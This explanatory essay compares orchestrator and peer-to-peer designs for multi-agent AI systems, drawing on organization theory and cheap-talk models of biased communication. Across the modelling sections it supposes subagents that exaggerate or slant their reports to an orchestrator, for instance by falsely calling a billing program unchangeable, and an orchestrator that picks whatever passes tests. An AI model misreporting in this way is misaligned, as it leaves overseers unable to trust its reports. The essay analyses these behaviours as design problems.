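# Orchestrator and peer-to-peer architectures for multi-agent AI systems, in light of organization theory

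## Orchestrators, peers and the choice between them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on one job. Companies use these systems to write software, research questions that take more reading than one agent can manage, and sort streams of customer requests or security alerts. Each agent sees only part of the job, so the designer has to decide how to coordinate them. In one common design, an agent called the orchestrator divides the job, assigns the pieces, receives the results and decides what happens next. In a peer-to-peer design, the agents exchange information directly and none has authority over the others. Managers and economists have argued over much the same choice in firms for about a century, and researchers can now compare the predictions of their theories with the behavior of AI agents.

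### What an agent sees

An agent here is a language model (or another learned policy) that acts in a loop, in which it observes, chooses an action and sees the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in terms of a history, the record of everything the agent has done and seen. The agent uses its history to choose an action, usually a call to a tool such as a web search. The environment returns an observation, and the action and observation are added to the history before the next step. Models read text in small units called tokens, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. When the history exceeds this maximum, the system cuts some of it. The rest is the agent's context, which is the only information the agent has besides what the model learned in training.

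Each agent in a multi-agent system has its own context. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a customer-support agent diagnosing a fault. The agent needs a few facts from the customer's order history, which runs to more than 2,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant, so it has a subagent read the history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. A subagent does one part of a larger task and sees mainly the information for that part. Passing a task or a result between agents like this is called a handoff. The handoff keeps the irrelevant text out of the support agent's context, but it also discards at least 95 percent of what the subagent read. If the cause of the fault was in the discarded text, the support agent has no way to notice. Anthropic compares repeated handoffs to a game of telephone, and says a multi-agent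 system typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task.

The following example illustrates most of the questions below. A company wants a mobile app and the server it connects to. One subagent builds the app and another builds the server, and each must choose a format for the data that passes between them. The app's agent has learned that many users have poor connections, so it favors small replies that each contain everything for one screen. The server's agent has learned that an old billing program reads the same data and needs a different layout. Neither agent has the other's information. If each picks the format that suits its own half, somebody has to write and maintain conversion code. If both use the same format, that format will suit at least one half less well.

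Anthropic advises that app and server work can proceed in parallel once they have a well-defined contract, meaning a fixed agreement on the format of their messages. The example starts before the contract exists, when somebody still has to write it.

### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues sort agent systems by who may send messages to whom.

| Arrangement | Message links | In the example |
|---|---|---|
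| Single agent | None | One agent builds both halves in one context |
| Independent | Each agent to an aggregator, none between agents | Two agents work without contact, and a program bundles the results |
| Centralized | Orchestrator with each subagent | Both subagents report their constraints to the orchestrator |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | The two agents compare constraints directly |
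| Hybrid | Orchestrator with each subagent, plus some links between subagents | The two compare constraints directly and also report to the orchestrator |

The same label can describe quite different systems. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an aggregator joins the independent agents' outputs without comparing them, so any gain must come from parallel work alone. *Agents that Matter* (2026) uses the same classification, but its independent system returns the first successful attempt. Kim and colleagues tested all five arrangements on six sets of tasks, and the best arrangement varied with the task.

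Some systems combine the two architectures. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, built one with a parameter that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a central controller plans, assigns and reviews the whole task. At 1, the task goes to a network of agents, each of which can do the work, split it or forward it to a neighbor. At values in between, a coordinator divides the task into units and sends each unit at random to the controller or the network. The parameter sets both the size of the units and the odds of sending them to one or the other. In five of six test settings, some intermediate value had a higher mean accuracy than either 0 or 1.

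That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because thirteen of the fifteen positions Peng and colleagues tried were intermediate. If the degree of centralization made no difference, an intermediate position would still come out on top about 87 percent of the time by chance. The experiment does establish that centralization comes in degrees, and that a designer can vary it while keeping the same model and agents.

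### Three things that "centralized" can mean

Message links do not determine who makes decisions. Kim and colleagues treat decision authority as a separate setting, so an orchestrator may or may not have the power to override a subagent. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, instead defines a centralized system as one in which a single orchestrator holds decision authority over the whole collaboration. The two definitions usually describe the same systems, which may be why the word "centralized" causes little trouble until someone tries to explain a result. The word covers at least three separate facts: where information goes, who holds the decision right (the authority to make a given choice), and who does the work.

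Information can pass through a center while decisions stay local. In a message bus, agents publish events to a central router, which delivers each event to the agents that subscribe to its topic. For example, a suspicious login goes to the agent that analyzes identities, and unusual network traffic goes to the agent that investigates networks. The router determines which agents receive an alert, but each recipient decides how to respond.

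Decision rights can also change while the message links stay the same. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had two kinds of team write business reports about 43 laptops. Both had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same worker prompts and tools, and both worked through a blackboard, a shared store that the agents read and add to. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject work and require its author to revise it, at most twice per report. In the flat team, the manager could only comment. The teams also differed slightly in information, because the hierarchical manager reviewed the entire blackboard after every step, while the flat one reviewed only the latest contribution. The experiment is still much closer to a test of authority alone than a comparison of two whole software frameworks would be.

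Several agents can read, search and advise while one agent makes all the changes. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recommends such systems, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In the running example, one agent would write both the app and the server after hearing from two others who had studied the constraints.

RoCo, a robotics system cited in *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026), also mixes the two architectures. Its language-model agents, one per robot arm, discuss the plan as peers, and a central planner then computes the movements of all the arms. Office managers have long had a notation for such cases, which marks each person on a project as Responsible, Accountable, Consulted or Informed. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies this notation to agents,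 with the rule that at most one role in a team may be Accountable.

### The same question in firms

All of this is familiar in organization theory, where the unit that gathers information need not be the unit that decides. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) traces that idea through several decades of the literature, starting with Herbert Simon in the 1940s. The question is which unit should make which decisions, and its best-known statement is about whole economies.

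Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether one authority should plan an economy or many people should each plan their own part. He thought the answer depended on whether it is easier to bring all the dispersed knowledge to the center or to give each individual the extra knowledge needed to fit in with everyone else. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. This knowledge cannot reach a central board as statistics, because compiling statistics lumps together items whose differences may be what the decision depends on. Hayek therefore left the decision to the "man on the spot".

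Hayek called this only part of the answer, since the man on the spot does not know enough about the rest of the economy. Prices supply the information he lacks. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize on it without needing to know why. The agents in the running example have no price for a data format, so any information the server's agent needs about poor connections has to reach it in a message that somebody decides to send.

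Within firms, the dispute has been about managers' role in coordination. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) contrasts two authorities on the subject. The business historian Alfred Chandler held that a firm with many units but no managerial hierarchy above them is "little more than a federation of autonomous offices", unable to provide the administrative coordination that raises productivity. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for decades, gave the heads of its divisions great authority and coordinated them through committees. His General Technical Committee of 1923 brought engineers from the divisions together to exchange information and resolve differences. Sloan thus centralized information to a degree but left decision rights with each division's general manager.

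Alonso and colleagues give examples of firms that took each position. Procter & Gamble is among those that centralized when they needed more coordination, and PepsiCo is among those that left their divisions to work out joint projects themselves. These cases are weak evidence for either position, because the firms differed in many other ways. The dispute does clarify the trade-off, however. A local manager is good at adaptation, which means fitting a decision to local conditions, but is unsure what the other managers will do and may not care enough about the effect on them. Headquarters can make the divisions' decisions match if it knows what each division knows.

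### Why the center may be badly informed

An orchestrator may lack the information it needs for either of two reasons. The first is limited capacity. People can write and read only so much, so a report leaves things out even when its author isn't trying to hide anything. Team theory, which goes back to work by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner in 1972, studies organizations under this limit alone. It assumes that everyone acts in the organization's interest, and examines how to arrange decisions when information is dispersed and takes time and effort to communicate or process.

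The limit also applies to AI agents. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) treats the context window as a direct counterpart of bounded rationality, Simon's idea that people decide with limited information and limited ability to process it. It concludes that designers should work on the structure of the organization rather than the training of individual agents. That conclusion seems premature, since training could also teach a subagent to write better summaries.

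The other reason is conflicting interests. A division manager who cares mostly about the division's own profit has a reason to exaggerate its needs, and Alonso and colleagues formally modeled what happens when headquarters knows this. A subagent earns no profit, but instructions to build the best possible server may be enough to bias it toward the server. If asked about the billing program, it might report that the program cannot be changed, even though a change would take an afternoon.

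Both failures look alike to the orchestrator, which receives a report with an important fact missing or wrong. They need different remedies. Longer reports and larger context windows ease a shortage of capacity, but they do little about a slanted report, because the truth about the billing program would have fitted into one sentence.

### What developers do now

*InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing agent systems, describes centralized designs as among the most widely used in practice. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) recommends that most teams that have already found a single agent insufficient start with an orchestrator and subagents, and change the design only when they see where it struggles. The reason given is that this design handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. The guide contains no measurements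 comparing its patterns, so the recommendation is the considered opinion of a company that has watched many teams build such systems.

The guide covers five patterns, which do not match the five arrangements in the table. The simplest is the generator-verifier pair, in which one agent produces something and another checks it, returning it with feedback until it passes or the attempts run out. If nobody has defined what counts as passing, the verifier approves everything. The next pattern is the orchestrator with subagents, whose weakness is that every discovery has to go through the orchestrator. When an agent checking code for security finds a flaw that matters to an agent reviewing the architecture, the orchestrator has to recognize the connection and pass the finding on, and details tend to get lost after several such handoffs.

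Anthropic distinguishes the remaining patterns largely by how long workers must remember things and whether they need one another's findings. In an agent team, workers stay alive between assignments and build up knowledge of their own area, which suits tasks such as moving many separate services to a new framework. They cannot easily share findings as they work, so two of them may make incompatible changes. The message bus suits work whose steps nobody can predict, but if the router drops an event, the system fails without reporting an error. The last pattern, shared state, has no coordinator. Agents read and write a common store, so each sees the others' findings at once. They may duplicate work, or get stuck replying to each other's notes and using tokens until a stopping rule ends the loop.

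For the app and the server, the choice of architecture matters before the agents have agreed on a format. An orchestrator could pass the billing constraint to the app's agent if it recognized that the constraint mattered. Workers in an agent team might each finish half the product before discovering the mismatch. A shared store would make the constraint visible to both agents as soon as the server's agent wrote it down, though neither would have final authority over the format.

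Products mix these patterns, and the same name can refer to different arrangements. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding tool, also uses the term "agent teams", but these teammates message one another directly while a lead assigns tasks and combines results. The table would class this as a hybrid. A companion page, Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, tells users to choose a method by asking who coordinates the work, whether the workers need to talk to each other, and whether they edit the same files. These questions come close to separating authority, information and work.

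As the team feature shows, a diagram of a system can be misleading about which agent has authority. A teammate that starts in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval before it changes anything. But according to Anthropic, the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, and the lead never reviews it. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Here the lead has formal authority over the plan, while real authority lies with the teammate.

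## A model of biased, better-informed subagents

An orchestrator that suspects a subagent of slanting its reports can discount them, but a subagent that expects the discount has a reason to slant them further. Economists have worked out how much information still gets through, and when the decision-maker would do better to let the informed party decide. They were modeling managers and experts, but the mathematics applies whenever one party has information, another makes the decision, and their goals differ.

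### One informed agent

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the basic model. A sender knows a fact that a receiver needs and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, which means that sending it has no direct effect on payoffs, it commits nobody to anything, and the receiver cannot verify it.

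Suppose the orchestrator in the running example must decide what share of a budget to give the server's agent. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the server's agent knows it. The orchestrator's loss is the square of the gap between θ and the share it grants. The server's agent always wants 0.1 more than θ.

Exact reports cannot survive here. If the orchestrator believed them, the agent would add 0.1 to each figure. If the orchestrator then subtracted 0.1, the agent would add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender ends up revealing only which of several intervals contains θ. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.)

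With a bias of 0.1, the agent has two meaningful messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The orchestrator responds with the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent. It prefers the low response when θ is lower and the high response when θ is higher, so it gains nothing by lying. A third message is impossible because each interval must be 0.4 longer than the one below it, and three such intervals would not fit between 0 and 1.

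When the orchestrator acts on the agent's message, its average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without any message, it would grant 0.5 every time and lose 0.083 on average. If it lets the agent choose, the agent always takes θ + 0.1, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.01. Delegating to an agent with a known bias therefore produces about a third of the loss that comes from acting on its message.

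Wouter Dessein generalized this comparison in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A principal should delegate rather than communicate if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the budget example, delegation is better until the bias reaches about 0.29, beyond which the orchestrator should ignore the agent and grant 0.5. The relative advantage of delegation is largest when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.05, the loss under the best communication is 0.0159, more than six times the loss of 0.0025 under delegation. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the agent's choice usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

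### Two subagents whose choices must match

With one agent there is nothing to coordinate. Alonso and colleagues extended the analysis to two divisions whose decisions have to fit both local conditions and each other. To apply their model to the running example, picture the possible data formats as points on a line. The format that would suit the app best is θ₁, and the one that would suit the server best is θ₂. The app ends up with format d₁ and the server with d₂. The app's payoff is

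π₁ = −(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The first term is the loss from a format that does not suit the app, and the second is the loss from a mismatch with the server, such as the extra work of writing conversion code. The need for coordination, δ, weights a mismatch relative to a poor local fit. The server's payoff π₂ has the same form, so each mismatch enters the project's total payoff twice.

The app's agent knows θ₁, the server's agent knows θ₂, and the orchestrator knows neither. All three know that θ₁ and θ₂ are independent and uniformly distributed over ranges centered on zero. The orchestrator maximizes π₁ + π₂. The app's agent maximizes λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂, where λ is its own-task bias. The agent weighs both halves equally when λ is 1/2 and gives the server no weight when λ is 1. The server's agent has the same bias toward the server.

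The designer first decides who holds the decision rights. Each subagent then learns its own conditions, and the two subagents simultaneously send one message each. Under centralization, the messages go to the orchestrator, which chooses both formats. Under decentralization, the subagents message each other, and then each chooses its own format without seeing the other's choice.

An orchestrator that has read the messages sets

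d₁ = g·E(θ₁) + (1 − g)·E(θ₂), with g = (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ)

where E(θ₁) and E(θ₂) are its best estimates. The server's format d₂ has the two weights swapped. With δ = 0 it gives each half the format that seems to suit it. At δ = 1 the weights are 60 and 40 percent, and as δ grows they approach an even compromise. A subagent that decides for itself sets

d₁ = [λθ₁ + δ·E(d₂)]/(λ + δ)

It uses the true θ₁, which it knows, and needs the other's message only to predict d₂.

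### Why subagents exaggerate

An app's agent that cares only about the app (λ = 1) gains by exaggerating if the orchestrator treats every report as true. With δ = 1 and θ₁ = 1, a truthful report leads to d₁ = 0.6 and d₂ = 0.4 on average over the server's possible needs, and the app's loss is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. If the agent reports 1.5 instead, the formats become 0.9 and 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.10. The orchestrator gives more weight to matching the formats than this agent wants, so the agent overstates the app's need to pull the compromise toward the app.

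A peer has a similar motive. From the app's point of view, the server's agent gives too little weight to matching the app, so the app's agent wants its peer to expect an extreme choice. With the same numbers, the app's agent would ideally report 3 to a peer that believes it. On average, the server would then move all the way to the app's preferred format.

The general formulas give the amount by which each subagent would like to inflate its report, as a fraction of the truth:

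- to an orchestrator: b_C = (2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ)
- to a peer: b_D = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ)/(λ(1 − λ) + δ)

A receiver who understands these motives does not take the reports literally, and again learns only which interval the need lies in. This time the intervals are tiny near zero, where a subagent has almost nothing to exaggerate, and grow wider toward the extremes. With λ = 0.75 and δ = 1, the strongest message to an orchestrator covers 36 to 100 percent of the largest possible need, and the strongest message to a peer covers 21 to 100 percent.

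Alonso and colleagues measure the damage by the share of θ's variance that remains after the message, which I call the share of information lost, S. It equals b/(3 + 4b), where b is b_C for messages to an orchestrator and b_D for messages between peers. S ranges from zero, when nobody wants to exaggerate, to a quarter, when a message reveals only whether θ is positive or negative.

When coordination matters more, the orchestrator puts more weight on matching the two halves and responds less to what either one needs. Each subagent then has to overstate its case more to have any effect, so vertical communication gets worse. Between peers, the same change makes the receiver more willing to follow the sender, so the sender has less to gain by exaggerating and horizontal communication improves. With λ = 0.75, increasing δ from 0.25 to 4 raises the share lost on the way to an orchestrator from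 3.6 to 9.0 percent and lowers the share lost between peers from 15.1 to 10.8 percent.

The two shares converge as δ grows without limit, but they never cross. An orchestrator that weighs both halves equally is closer to each subagent's aims than the subagents are to each other's. A rise in λ distorts only the sender's side of vertical communication, but between peers it also distorts how the receiver will act.

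### Which arrangement wins

If the variances of θ₁ and θ₂ add up to 1, the expected payoffs of the whole project are

- centralization: −[A_C + (1 − A_C)·S_C]
- decentralization: −[A_D + B_D·S_D]

where

- A_C = 2δ/(1 + 4δ)
- A_D = 2δ(λ² + δ)/(λ + 2δ)²
- B_D = δ²(4λ³ + 6λ²δ + 2δ² − λ²)/[(λ + δ)²(λ + 2δ)²]

The A terms are the losses that would remain if every message were perfectly informative. At δ = 1, A_C is 0.4, so the first-best payoff, with full information and unbiased decisions, is −0.400. An orchestrator that learned nothing would get −1.

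For λ = 0.75 and δ = 1, centralization gives b_C = 0.5 × 1/1.75 = 0.286 and S_C = 0.286/4.143 = 0.069, so the payoff is −(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.069) = −0.4414. Decentralization gives b_D = 0.5 × 1.75/1.1875 = 0.737, S_D = 0.737/5.947 = 0.124, A_D = 3.125/7.5625 = 0.4132 and B_D = 6.5/23.16 = 0.2807. Its payoff is −(0.4132 + 0.2807 × 0.124) = −0.4480, so centralization has the higher payoff. The same steps give the other rows.

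| λ | δ | Information lost, vertical | Information lost, horizontal | Payoff, centralized | Payoff, decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 3.6% | 6.4% | −0.4214 | −0.4196 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 6.9% | 12.4% | −0.4414 | −0.4480 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.0% | 18.2% | −0.4600 | −0.5000 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.6% | 15.1% | −0.2768 | −0.2726 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 9.0% | 10.8% | −0.5182 | −0.5232 |

In the worked case, the orchestrator loses 0.367 to poor local fit and 0.074 to mismatches, while the peers lose 0.272 and 0.176. Decentralization always adapts to local conditions at least as well as centralization does, but it never coordinates better.

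Alonso and colleagues show in Proposition 5 which advantage is larger. If λ is above 1/2 but no higher than 17/28 (about 0.607), decentralization is better for every positive δ. If δ is below about 0.193, decentralization is better whatever the bias. For larger δ, decentralization is better when λ is below a cutoff, and centralization is better when λ is above it. The cutoff is about 0.657 at δ = 1 and falls toward 17/28 as δ rises. The two arrangements perform equally well when λ = 1/2 or δ = 0, and in the limit as δ goes to infinity.

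Surprisingly, slightly biased peers outperform an orchestrator even when a mismatch between their decisions would be very harmful. A small bias barely harms their decisions directly, because that harm grows with the square of the bias, whereas the harm to communication grows in direct proportion to it. Peers lose more information than an orchestrator, but they need it less because each already knows its own conditions. For small biases at δ = 1, lost information harms peers' performance about four-fifths as much as it harms an orchestrator's.

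The differences are modest. At λ = 0.6, the better arrangement lowers the total loss by 0.0018, less than half a percent, while informative messages improve the orchestrator's outcome by nearly 0.6. The theorem gives good reason to doubt that tight coordination always needs a center, but it does little to justify rebuilding a working system.

The symmetry of the model also matters. Suppose the server's agent chooses first and the app's agent then adapts to that choice. The app's agent no longer has to guess, but the server's agent knows that the other will adjust, so it favors its own interests more, and the app's agent exaggerates more in the message it sends beforehand. With equal variances, centralization then performs better at any bias above 1/2 once δ is large enough. For any given δ, decentralization still performs better if the bias is small enough.

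### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Several of the model's assumptions fit division managers better than language models.

| Assumption | For AI agents | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check a message | Fails if the orchestrator can read full transcripts | With free reading, centralization is never worse |
| Messages cost nothing to write or read | Fails, since both use tokens and context | Information goes missing even without bias |
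| Each subagent knows its own conditions exactly | Often fails | Both arrangements do worse |
| Subagents favor their own part | Depends on instructions and training | The arrangements tie |
| Everyone knows the size of the bias | Usually fails | The designer has to choose under uncertainty |
| Senders and receivers anticipate each other perfectly | Doubtful | The ranking can reverse |
| The decision-maker cannot commit to a rule | Fails if a program enforces the rule | Centralization is never worse |
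| There is one round of messages | Usually fails | Little or none in this model |
| The center wants the best total result | Plausible if the orchestrator's task is the whole job | Small departures change little |

Access to transcripts makes the biggest difference. A manager cannot inspect everything a subordinate has seen, but software can store every file a subagent opened and every tool result it received. If the orchestrator can read all of it at no cost, S_C falls to 0 and centralization reaches the first best of −0.400 at any bias. Peers that read each other's transcripts still favor their own halves. At δ = 1 they get −0.4024, −0.4132 and −0.4444 for biases of 0.6, 0.75 and 1. Centralization is then never worse than the peer-to-peer arrangement, and the two tie only where the bias or the need for coordination makes no difference.

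This effect depends on whether the orchestrator can see the evidence itself. Cheaper messages would not produce it, since the model of Alonso and colleagues already assumes that communication costs nothing. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. Requiring a subagent to attach tool results to its claims brings its reports closer to verifiable disclosure. The subagent can still omit evidence, and even a full transcript won't include results from a test it never ran. If the server's agent never checks whether the billing program can change, the orchestrator can't find out by reading that agent's whole history. Reading whole histories also uses up the context that the orchestrator was saving by using subagents.

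### Where the bias comes from

In firms, the bias is partly deliberate. Managers work harder for their divisions when their pay depends on the results, and Alonso and colleagues give this as one reason firms do not simply set λ to 1/2. Before 1918, General Motors paid division managers a share of their own division's profits, and some could gain by acting against the corporation's interests. A later bonus plan also rewarded contributions to the whole company, and Alfred Sloan thought it had done almost as much as the coordinating committees to make decentralization work. In the 1990s, BP's exploration division split into almost 50 business units, whose leaders concentrated on their own results. It then added peer groups and began to consider help given to other units when promoting people. These cases fit the model, but they are anecdotes, and Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical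 study that had tested its predictions.

A subagent doesn't need a profit share to motivate it, which removes that reason for the bias. A designer can tell both subagents to maximize the quality of the whole product. If this produces λ = 1/2, they have no reason to exaggerate, the two arrangements perform equally well, and only the limits on communication matter. Instructions may not achieve this, since agents with a common task can still conflict. Training is another way to reduce the bias. Alonso and colleagues conjecture that firms free to choose their incentives would decentralize, with strong divisional rewards where coordination matters little and balanced rewards where it matters a lot. By analogy, narrow instructions are fairly safe for two subagents working on unrelated features, but risky for two that share a data format.

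The tie at λ = 1/2 is specific to this model. The same economists later found, in *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (2015), that a centralized firm can adapt better to local information even when local managers know more and conflicts of interest are negligible.

The designer of an AI system is also unlikely to know λ. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to models such as Dessein's, and treats the agent's values and accuracy as uncertain. It finds that a principal should delegate every possible decision only if the agent has nearly the same values. But delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense despite substantial misalignment, if the agent is accurate enough or has better options available. That supports giving the server's agent authority over the server's internal design but not over the shared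 format.

### Agents that are less strategic than the model

The equilibrium requires each party to work out how the other will interpret and use a message, which people do only partly. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a worker knew which of four situations had arisen and a manager did not. In three situations both preferred the same project, and in the fourth their preferences were opposed. The manager could either ask the worker for a message or delegate the choice and exclude some projects. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and misreported when they conflicted. Their messages were more informative than in the theory's pure-strategy equilibria, possibly because a modest share of managers took messages at face value.

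Credulity could matter a lot with language models if an orchestrator accepts a subagent's confident report without discounting it. Alonso and colleagues do not analyze credulous receivers, but their equations can be applied to them. Suppose that δ = 1, that each subagent inflates its report by the amount it would like best, and that the receiver believes the report. Centralization then gives −0.4094 at a bias of 0.6, −0.4490 at 0.75 and −0.5500 at 1, while decentralization gives −0.4131, −0.4931 and −1.0000 at the same biases.

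Centralization now does better in all three cases, including a bias of 0.6, where strategic agents do better as peers. At that bias, credulity helps both arrangements, because a precise figure with a small exaggeration is more useful than an honest but vague interval. At a bias of 1, credulity hurts both, and the peers do as badly as an orchestrator that has learned nothing. Proposition 5 is therefore unreliable for agents that exaggerate but do not expect others to.

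### Commitment, rounds of messages and the center's aims

The economists assume that an organization can commit in advance only to who holds the decision rights, not to how it will respond to a given report. They defend this assumption by citing research on property rights, which treats contracts as highly incomplete, and they model communication as too informal for the designer to structure. The assumption is essential to their result because if the center could commit to any rule, it could copy whatever decentralized subagents would have done, and centralization could never be worse.

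In the budget example, the orchestrator can do better by committing to a rule in advance. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that the best binding rule lets the informed agent choose freely up to a cap. With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and the average loss is about 0.0087, compared with 0.01 for full delegation and 0.031 for cheap talk. A human boss may struggle to keep to such a rule, but a few lines of code can enforce a cap on a subagent's budget. A language-model orchestrator that reads each report and then decides afresh is not bound by a rule, even if its instructions describe one.

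Real agents can also exchange many messages, while those in the model send one each. The economists chose this simplest form of talk, noting that nobody knew the best procedure even for the basic model with one sender. For that basic model with a bias of 0.1, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* that replacing one message in 126 with a random one lowers the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The noise makes the receiver respond more cautiously to some messages, which gives the sender less reason to distort them. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no neutral mediator can lower the loss below 0.0300.

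In *The art of brevity*, Alonso and Rantakari (2022) proved that one round of pairwise communication in the two-division model does as well as any longer conversation, with or without a mediator. An orchestrator that keeps questioning a biased subagent will therefore learn nothing more unless its questions produce evidence it can check.

Finally, the center in the model wants the best total result. The economists defend this assumption by arguing that a headquarters manager's skill shows in the performance of the whole organization. They add that the results would be similar if the center somewhat favored one division, as long as its aims remained a weighted average of the two managers' aims. An orchestrator whose task is the whole product may fit this description, but one that mainly tries to finish quickly does not, because neither subagent's aims include speed. Such an orchestrator might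 impose the first format that lets both halves pass their tests.

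## How context is lost between agents

Even an unbiased subagent has to shorten its reports, with incomplete information about what the recipient needs.

### One task through an orchestrator

Suppose a customer spends an hour describing the app and the server to the orchestrator, and mentions in passing that the company will start selling in Canada next year. The remark about Canada doesn't seem to concern the app or the server, so the orchestrator leaves it out of the one-page briefs it writes for the two subagents. Each subagent starts with no context beyond its brief, so neither can ask about the remark.

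Each subagent now explores on its own. The server's agent reads the old billing program's code, finds that the program takes prices in whole cents, and stores every price that way. The app's agent has not seen the billing program and assumes that prices arrive in dollars, since the app will display them in dollars. Neither agent sees a reason to ask anyone about the unit.

The agents then report back. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in the coding tool Claude Code "returns only the summary". The server's agent reports that the server is finished and its tests pass, but omits what it read in the billing program, the two layouts it abandoned, and the reason for using cents.

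When the orchestrator merges the halves, the app shows a $20 item at $2,000. The orchestrator can see both pieces of code but not the reasons behind them. The quickest repair is to switch the server to dollars, which fixes the app but breaks the billing program. An orchestrator whose context already holds a long job may also overlook information that is in the reports.

Shortening a report does no harm if the writer knows what the reader needs. For example, ten agents can find the largest number in ten lists by each reporting only the largest number in its own list. The server's agent doesn't know exactly what the app's agent needs. Suppose it has learned 40 facts, its summary has room for 5, and the app's agent needs one of the 40. If it chose at random, it would include that fact one time in eight. Language models do better than chance because they know roughly what an app needs from a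 server. Their guesses will be worst when a fact matters only because of something the other agent has learned.

### The same task between two peers

Sending a message directly to a peer takes one handoff instead of the two needed to go through an orchestrator. If a needed fact has an 80 percent chance of surviving each handoff, it reaches the app's agent 80 percent of the time by direct message and 64 percent of the time through an orchestrator. The recipient is also better able to judge whether the fact matters. An orchestrator might not recognize that "prices are in cents" is important, but an agent writing the price display would.

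Unless the designer gives both peers the customer's whole conversation, each starts with a brief that has the same gaps as before. Peers also lose information in other ways while they work. The server's agent has to think to mention the cents, and the app's agent can ask only about things it already suspects. If the message arrives after the app's agent has built twenty screens around dollars, it leads to rework or to an argument about who should do it. Because no agent is responsible for reading both halves, a mismatch that neither peer mentions can go unnoticed until it is found in testing or by a customer.

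People deal with lost context by talking. In June 2025, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, doubted that agents talking to each other would be much more reliable than a single agent working alone. People are good at telling one another the most important things they know, Yan wrote in a passage quoted on Arize's community forum, but "this efficiency takes nontrivial intelligence".

### Decisions that conflict without anyone noticing

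The passage comes from Yan's post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, which is better known for an example about Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator splits the job of copying the game between two subagents. As *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* retells it, the orchestrator asks one to build a moving background with green pipes and the other to build a bird that the player can move up and down. The first makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. Another agent then has to combine the two.

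Better briefs, such as giving both subagents the original request, would prevent some of this, but Yan argued that the bird and the background could still come out in different visual styles. The request does not specify a style, and neither subagent can see what the other has chosen. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, gives the two principles behind this argument. The first is that agents should share full traces, meaning the complete record of what each has done, and not just individual messages. The second is that every action carries implicit decisions, which produce bad results when they conflict. An orchestrator can't list all these decisions in advance, because most come up only during the work.

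The Flappy Bird example is an illustration, and it may exaggerate how often copies of one model disagree. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that make the same choices without any guidance. In one trial, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two copies of a model might well choose the same art style for Flappy Bird. But similar habits don't help when the right choice depends on a file that only one agent has read, and they do harm when the agents need to choose differently, as with the branch names.

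In a later version of the experiment, which measured how well agents work on shared code, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in one repository. In the largest groups, agents running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a substantial amount of shared work. Merge rates reflect only some conflicts. The app and the server, for example, would merge cleanly because they are in separate files, even though one counts in cents and the other in dollars.

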